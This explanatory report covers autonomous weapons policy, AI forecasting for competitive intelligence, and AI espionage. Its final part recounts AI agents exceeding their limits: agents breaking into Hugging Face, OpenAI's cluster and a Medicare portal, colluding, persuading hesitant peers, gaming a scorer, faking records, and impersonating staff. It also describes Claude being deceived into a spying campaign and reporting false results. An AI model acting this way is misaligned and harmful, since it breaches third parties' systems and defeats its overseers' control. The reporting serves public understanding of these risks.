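The clearest example from a current war is the "last-mile" drone. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report, AI takes control of these drones in the Russia–Ukraine war during the final approach. Usually an operator has already picked the target, so the drone is only partly autonomous, and the software keeps it on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Jamming, like speed, puts pressure on human control, because an army whose operators keep losing contact with their drones has a reason to make the drones more independent, even in a slow war.

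Other systems propose targets for people to approve, as Lavender did in Gaza and Maven in Iran, though the details are often disputed. Reports about a sworn declaration placed Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, close to American targeting work during the Iran campaign, but Daitzman found nothing in the public record establishing that it selected targets or authorised strikes.

It is even harder to establish whether a weapon has chosen and killed someone without a person's approval. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed people that way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons "are already a reality",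 but the Turkish news outlet Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Video rarely settles the question, because a strike looks the same whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Armies also keep their software settings secret, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their drones can do.

### American policy and nuclear pledges

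American policy leaves more room for autonomous weapons than officials' statements suggest. War Room (2026), a journal of the US Army War College, quotes former deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." The article takes this to mean that a human stays in the loop for lethal decisions. But the main rule, Directive 3000.09, is looser. Its 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military builds or uses them. It doesn't say that a person must approve each attack, and a commander who sends out a weapon without knowing which vehicle it will hit is still responsible for using it.

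Pressure to move quickly has grown since then. *How the military is computing the killing chain*, an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, describes memos in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite troops with technologists to experiment with drone swarms. Companies encourage the shift too. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) present their employer Scale AI's plan for moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Lacey considers even that too slow.

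States have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use them. These promises are political statements that nobody can enforce. They are easy to keep for a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike, because its leaders can wait to find out what happened before they respond. They would be much harder to keep for a state that feared losing all its weapons within minutes.

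A promise about the final decision also leaves out the warnings that lead to it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had replaced him, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the launch, but they might have received a false warning with only a few minutes to act on it. The UN General Assembly addressed this gap in 2025 when it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations, but its resolutions don't bind states. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place to negotiate something stronger, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus, as *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

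### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war already apply to them, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. States disagree about whether these laws are enough. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

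The ICRC wants a binding treaty but not a complete ban on autonomous weapons. It recommends prohibiting those that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is always a military objective, but a house becomes one only if an army uses it, and a sensor may not be able to detect that. Targeting people raises a similar problem because a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, seeks similar rules, and over 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

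The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty, arguing that existing law already provides a framework. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey take the same side, and that the American position hardened during 2026. Israel also opposed binding rules at the conference, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. China instead proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper, but it defined them so narrowly that a ban might affect few weapons that any army wants. Its criteria included that nobody can switch the weapon off once it is launched and that it kills indiscriminately.

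The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this affected the November conference. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

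The final text gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and on 24 November its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC 2026). Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere. His pessimism seems justified, since Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules in 2028.

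One alternative is the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. In October, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty written there could set clear standards, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. The United States, Russia and China, for example, never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2025, facing much the same choice as in the prisoner's dilemma, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia and didn't want to do without a weapon it had kept.

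### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no treaty in place, some of the limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

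On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day, and said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The war with Iran began the next day. The armed forces could not replace Claude immediately, and Lacey credits it with making Maven's targeting ten times faster.

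Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both decisions were interim, so neither settled whether the government could punish a supplier for refusing to drop such limits.

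The government reasonably argues that a private company should not decide how a country defends itself. Voters can't remove Anthropic's directors as they can a president, and a company that makes fighter jets doesn't choose their targets. Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its models fail, and that suppliers may normally refuse to sell for uses they consider unsafe. "Any lawful purpose" is also a weak limit when no law specifically forbids fully autonomous weapons. In *Is human control over AI even possible?*, Giesea says the dispute made him realise that he didn't know what human control meant, and anyone writing it into a contract would need to define it.

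Limits set by companies are fragile because the department can buy from a competitor with fewer limits, and every company knows this. Congress could instead write the limits into law. They would then apply to whichever company's model the armed forces used, and voters would have some say in them.

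## Can AI outdo human analysts at competitive intelligence?

AI systems can already read and summarise far more than any team of analysts, and the best predict public events about as well as expert forecasters. Their advantage is smaller when the answer depends on something a rival is hiding or faking, because good reasoning can't fully make up for missing or false evidence.

### Research, espionage and state intelligence

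A supermarket that sends someone into a rival's shop to write down the prices is doing competitive intelligence. If it bribes a manager there to reveal next month's prices, it is committing industrial espionage. IPO (2013), an American association of patent and trademark owners, uses that term for illegal methods from theft to bribery. The profession also rules out some conduct that may be legal. Toriola's *Industrial Espionage or Competitive Intelligence* notes that SCIP, the profession's main association, requires collection to be ethical as well as lawful. O'Reilly's handbook chapter *Addressing Legal and Ethical Issues* excludes lying and searching through a rival's rubbish. By that standard, an AI agent that posed as a customer to get a price quote would not be doing competitive intelligence, even if it broke no law.

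State intelligence has a similar purpose but also uses secret methods. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes it as a kind of delegation. A president can't sit in on another government's meetings, so an intelligence service recruits someone who can, and then interprets what it learns. Such spying usually breaks the other country's laws. Leaders who rely on an intelligence service give up some control over what they know, whether or not AI is involved. Despite their different methods, corporate and government analysts both have to work out what a rival will do from incomplete evidence, so experience in one field helps somewhat in understanding the other.

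### The intelligence cycle

According to *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), intelligence agencies have organised their work as a cycle for more than 80 years. Suppose a coffee machine maker wants to know whether its main rival will cut prices before Christmas. Its managers choose the question (direction). Its staff gather information (collection) and put it into a usable form (processing). Someone works out what it means (analysis) and gives the answer to whoever sets the company's prices (dissemination). That person will probably have more questions, which start the cycle again.

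Some AI systems can already help with direction by writing their own questions about the future and estimating the probability of each outcome, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes. An AGI that knew the coffee-machine business might tell the managers they were worrying about the wrong rival. But the managers would still have to decide what they wanted, such as whether to protect the company's profits or its market share.

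Collecting information from public sources is getting very cheap. For a forecasting contest, an AI agent from the startup Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. An AGI could follow every public source in every language and interview customers, but it still might not find out about a decision that only three executives have discussed. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human sources will remain necessary for learning what foreign leaders intend or what is on computers cut off from any network. Mulligan recruited such sources for the CIA, so he may be inclined to value them highly. Companies have even less access to secrets than intelligence agencies do, because they can't lawfully recruit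 spies.

AI has helped analysts longest with processing information. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it, and the software learned to label objects in the footage. An interview in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* argues for having machines count the trucks on a bridge so that analysts have more time to work out why the trucks are there. An AGI could also connect the trucks with shipping records, phone calls and satellite images, but it would need a way to tell which of these are reliable. Dover warns in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that adversaries can easily manipulate even the most sophisticated systems.

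Language models can quickly produce several explanations of the same evidence, and an AGI could test hundreds and revise them as news arrived. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that many of these explanations will be convincing but wrong, and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. Feedback is also scarce. The coffee-machine company will find out whether its rival cut prices, but it may never find out why, so neither its analysts nor its AI system can easily learn which explanation was right.

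AI could also change dissemination. A two-page report leaves out most of the hypotheses that the analyst considered and rejected. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes giving readers a searchable record of the whole analysis, and an AGI could answer their questions about it immediately. This won't help if leaders don't want to listen. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the loss of security clearances are leading American intelligence officers to keep quiet. An AI system has no career to protect, but a leader who dislikes its answers can replace it with a more agreeable system.

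Grunspan and her co-authors, who worked on digital strategy at the CIA, think the intelligence cycle is too slow. They want teams of people and AI systems to collect, analyse and share information at the same time, and eventually to influence what adversaries do as well as predict it. They admit that this depends on substantial advances in AI. Working this way would also remove some of the pauses in which an analyst might notice that a source is unreliable.

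### When the rival plants the evidence

Suppose the coffee-machine company thinks there is a 20% chance its rival will cut prices. It then notices that the rival has reserved a lot of advertising space. The rival has done this before 80% of its price cuts, but also in 20% of the periods when it didn't cut prices.

In 100 such periods, the rival would cut prices in 20 and reserve advertising in 16 of those. It would also reserve advertising in 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 reservations would come before a price cut, so a company that sees a reservation should raise its estimate of the chance of a price cut from 20% to 50%.

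Now suppose the rival learns that the company watches its advertising. The rival starts to reserve space that it later cancels, so that a real price cut will come as a surprise. It now reserves space in 48 of the 80 periods without a cut, or 60%. Only 16 of the 64 reservations come before a price cut, so the company should raise its estimate to just 25%.

| | Signals before a cut | Signals without a cut | Chance of a cut after a signal |
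|---|---|---|---|
| The rival plants nothing | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| The rival plants signals | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| The company detects three-quarters of the planted signals | 16 | 24 | 40% |

An AGI that saw only this signal should also answer 25%, because better reasoning can't extract information that the signal no longer contains. A company that didn't know about the trick would do worse, since it would still answer 50%.

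It might seem that an AI system could solve this by collecting more signals. The general rule is

odds after the signal = odds before it × P(signal if cut) / P(signal if no cut)

The company starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. An honest signal multiplies the odds by 4, so two independent ones raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. When the rival plants signals, each one multiplies the odds by only 4/3, and the company needs five to get past 50%. This assumes the rival fakes each signal independently. If it fakes them all together, the four after the first add almost nothing.

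AI also makes deception easier. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. If the fakes were perfect, an eavesdropper would have a 1 in 11 chance of picking a real call. A human source who knew which calls had taken place could make the intercepts useful again, even without knowing what was said. But Mulligan warns that an informant with no real access could also use a language model to invent plausible reports and forge photographs to go with them.

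An AGI could help by looking for fakes, as in the last row of the table, or by finding signals that are hard to fake. Salespeople may already have some of these signals. Sales calls were the top source of competitive intelligence in an April 2026 survey of 101 marketing managers at software companies, reported in MarketingProfs' *How B2B SaaS Marketers Get Competitive Intelligence*. If the rival wanted several customers to say it had just offered them 15% off, it would have to make real offers. But customers might exaggerate such offers to get a discount.

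### How AI forecasters compare with people

Forecasting contests offer the best public evidence of how well AI handles the analysis itself. The organisers ask for the probability of an event, wait for the outcome and often calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

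ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In an early comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower scores are better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably already had. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent news. A test found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), but that doesn't establish that they are equally accurate.

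Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

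Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and both the human and AI forecasters could see a recent price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due and found that 442 did significantly worse. This test is harsh because the price supplied with the questions was ten days older. However, about three-quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard also did no better than they would have by copying the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, but neither lead is conclusive given the number of entries tested.

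Betting markets rarely cover what a particular company will do, so an AI doing competitive intelligence usually has no market price to draw on. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the figures understate what AI can do, but the gap shows how much a forecaster can gain from seeing a crowd's estimate.

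AI systems took three of the top five places, including first and second, in the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027.

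AI has probably caught up with very good individual forecasters on short-term questions about public events, though perhaps not with teams of them. For many users, price will matter more than any remaining gap in accuracy. Superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a company could afford to ask about every product its rivals sell.

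### What the forecasting questions leave out

A company usually needs to know what would happen if it did something. For example, would the rival follow if the coffee-machine company cut its prices first? When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

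Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Companies often cut prices when their sales are already falling, so "if we cut prices, sales will probably be low" might be true even if the cut would increase sales. To test whether AI can separate cause from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real market.

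The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, while a company deciding whether to build a factory needs forecasts for years ahead. A forecaster at the startup Mantic thinks people still predict better than AI that far ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, by the end of the year. If OpenAI's solution holds up, the low forecast is a bad sign for any government that relies on forecasts to judge how close a rival is to AGI.

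Most contest questions also concern events that no one stages to fool forecasters, such as a hantavirus outbreak. A company or an army, however, may go to great lengths to mislead whoever is watching it. Success in the Metaculus Cup is therefore a poor guide to how an AI system would cope with planted evidence.

### How analysts use AI

The CIA tested 300 AI projects in about a year, including ones for translation and data processing (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, and that all its analysis software would include "AI co-workers" within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Press accounts gave no figures for the report's accuracy. The agency's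 director, John Ratcliffe, has said it "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

Ellis also said people would keep making the important decisions. But the CIA wants its AI assistants to draft assessments and to help verify findings. If similar models do both jobs, they may make the same mistakes, and the officer who makes the decision will see a report that appears to have been verified.

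Companies have published more numbers, mostly about how often they use AI. In Crayon's *State of Competitive Intelligence 2025*, 60% of competitive intelligence teams said they used it every day, mainly to summarise documents and analyse large amounts of data. In the April 2026 survey, only 21% of marketing managers said they got competitive intelligence from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 14% from dedicated tools. The surveys asked different people different questions, and Crayon sells competitive intelligence software, so its respondents may be unusually keen on such tools.

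Crayon's *The 2026 State of Competitive Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring a benefit. Among teams that used AI agents in sales, 82% reported an effect on revenue, compared with 42% of other teams. The agents may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies with money to spend are more likely both to buy AI agents and to increase their sales. A useful study would give AI to randomly chosen analysts and later check whose predictions came true.

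Better analysis may also have little effect if nobody acts on it. The *Global Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) from Valona, another company that sells to intelligence teams, describes 63% of such teams as stuck between reacting to events and helping to set strategy.

### Who gains from cheap analysis

Cheap tools give small organisations abilities that only the richest used to have. The United States launched 145 spy-satellite missions between 1959 and 1972 under its CORONA programme, which no small country could have copied, according to CSIS's *Responding to OSINT*. Today anyone can order a commercial satellite image that shows details about 30 centimetres across. Small companies benefit too, since most intelligence teams are tiny. In Forrester's *Five Findings About Today’s Market And Competitive Intelligence Programs*, 13 of 21 respondents had teams of five people or fewer.

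Jeffrey Liang's win in the Metaculus Cup is a good example of this levelling. He built his system in under 150 hours, spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data, and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. But systems like his build on large language models from a handful of companies that spend huge sums on computing power, and those companies could keep their best models for themselves or charge more for them.

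Private data could also favour the rich. Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls, which ordinary chatbots can't easily reach. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts. A founder of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets so thoroughly that ordinary investors will no longer make money there. His co-founder turned $35 into about $1.9 million on one of these markets in seven months. That money came from people who had bet the other way, though luck may have played a part, since the return was one of the best in the market's history.

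Mulligan's account of horse racing suggests how both arguments could be right. In the 1980s, gamblers who used statistics made fortunes from those who relied on experience. Then everyone got the same data and software, the odds began to reflect them, and the advantage went back to people who noticed details the models left out, such as a slight injury. AI may do the same to competitive intelligence. If every coffee-machine company can analyse public information equally well, the one that learns most from its own customers will have the advantage. A company with 10,000 customers will probably hear about a rival's discount before one with 50.

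## Can AI systems spy, and can they be trusted with secrets?

AI systems can already do most of the hands-on work of breaking into computers and sorting the stolen files, although people still chose the targets in the best-documented spying campaign. Trusting AI systems with secrets is harder. In 2026, agents from several companies entered outside computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. An AI system is also a valuable secret itself, and rivals can copy some of its abilities without breaking in.

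### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, but the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

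Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The times in the table come from two examples it gives.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several networks at once | Left it to work alone |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses and prepared an attack (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
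| Moving through the network | Tested stolen passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

If every four hours of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise about 24 break-ins at once.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its reports. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

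Some outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that would let defenders check its account. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or explain why the company blames China. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders as protection against such attacks. But it had little to gain from admitting that spies had fooled its product, or that the product had produced false information. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work measures effort rather than importance, since people still chose the targets and decided what to steal.

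### How well AI can attack a network

Controlled tests avoid some of these doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

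A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, taking over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. In such a long task, small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time.

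These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attack would then get through all 32 steps unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a model that succeeded 60% of the time without a defender would succeed about 12% of the time. But spying, unlike a disarming nuclear strike, doesn't have to succeed almost everywhere, and a spy agency that attacked 30 such networks could still expect to gain control of three or four.

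AISI also tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The trend is uncertain because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test no longer shows where its limits are.

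### A lead that doesn't last

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the first state to use AI well for hacking and cyber defence will gain a "significant but perishable" advantage. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he notes that AI automates both attacks on software and its defence. People disagree about which will benefit more over time, but he argues that moving first helps either way. The first state can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also hide ways into its rivals' systems, which might deter them from attacking.

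Such a lead ends when rivals get similar tools, so its value depends on how quickly the leader uses it. Suppose a government is six months ahead, and its AI finds 1,000 flaws in the government's systems. If the government fixes half of the remaining flaws every three months, it will have fixed 750 by the time its rival catches up. If fixing half takes a year, it will have fixed only about 290.

Danzig worries that the US Department of Defense will be slow. He says it doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". He also objects to waiting for AGI, because AI improves much faster at some skills than at others.

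His argument is stronger for repairs than for hidden access. A repaired flaw stays repaired, but a rival may discover hidden access to its systems once its own AI is good enough. Hidden access is also an awkward deterrent, because a rival has to know about it to be deterred and will then start looking for it.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Spy agencies have to worry about their own staff as well as foreign hackers, and an AI agent with access to secret files would be another insider risk. In several cases in 2026, AI agents went well beyond what their developers had allowed.

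The largest known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents from an OpenAI hacking test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

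The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they gained full control of one of the company's research clusters before an alert on 19 July led it to investigate. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such warnings.

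The Australian case was smaller but involved a government. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

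OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August but did not tell Medicare's operator until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. The operator's staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent it. At an October hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive called the break-in "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

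Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on bzh.life. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, adds Meta to the list and mentions an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

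Nobody knows the true number of such incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a count by Manifold Security, which sells protection against them, of 59 public reports by 30 October. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

### What the agents were after

According to early accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). METR studied the agents' messages and written reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work.

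OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon found a way to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face to look for data that would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI's scorer did not check the record, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the answers they already had.

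This differs from seeking power, because an agent that wants to pass a test has little use for a company's servers afterwards. But the difference became less clear as the attack went on. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to seek power on a small scale, collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the whole group.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though at least one agent refused.

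METR's conclusions have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on error-prone AI systems to analyse the records, and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. About 7% of the agents' records contained actions the agents had faked. The faking METR found was on a small scale, but METR could not rule out having missed better fakes.

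In Australia, the agent seems to have wanted only the medical statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Other agents were similarly persistent in October, when the research company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 of them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's Russian article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and found the real one again. The article mentions no comparison group that had permission to stop, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions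 mattered.

If persistence is the main problem, developers could reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI's figures suggest this would help. Its hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But customers want agents that keep trying when a task is hard, and an agent often can't tell a hard task from an impossible one.

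### Would an AI system keep a secret?

An AI agent's motive matters less than its behaviour to an agency with secrets to protect, because copying a file exposes it just as much when the agent is only trying to pass a test. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, some models also leaked documents to a rival company, but the experimenters had designed the situations to encourage this.

Unlike human insiders, copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on thousands. A foreign service could also rehearse its lies on a public version of the same model until one worked, whereas it usually gets one chance to recruit a human official and risks arrest. The GTG-1002 case shows that a false identity can be enough to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

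An agency can limit the damage from a leak by giving each agent only the files it needs, as it does with human staff. But this would remove much of the benefit of an AI analyst, which comes from connecting information across many sources. Agencies will probably have to accept less useful agents for their most sensitive work, at least until they have better ways to test them.

### When the AI is the secret

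An AI company's most valuable file may be the weights of its best model, the numbers the model learned in training. A rival with a copy could run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer did. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online, a leak that proved hard to undo.

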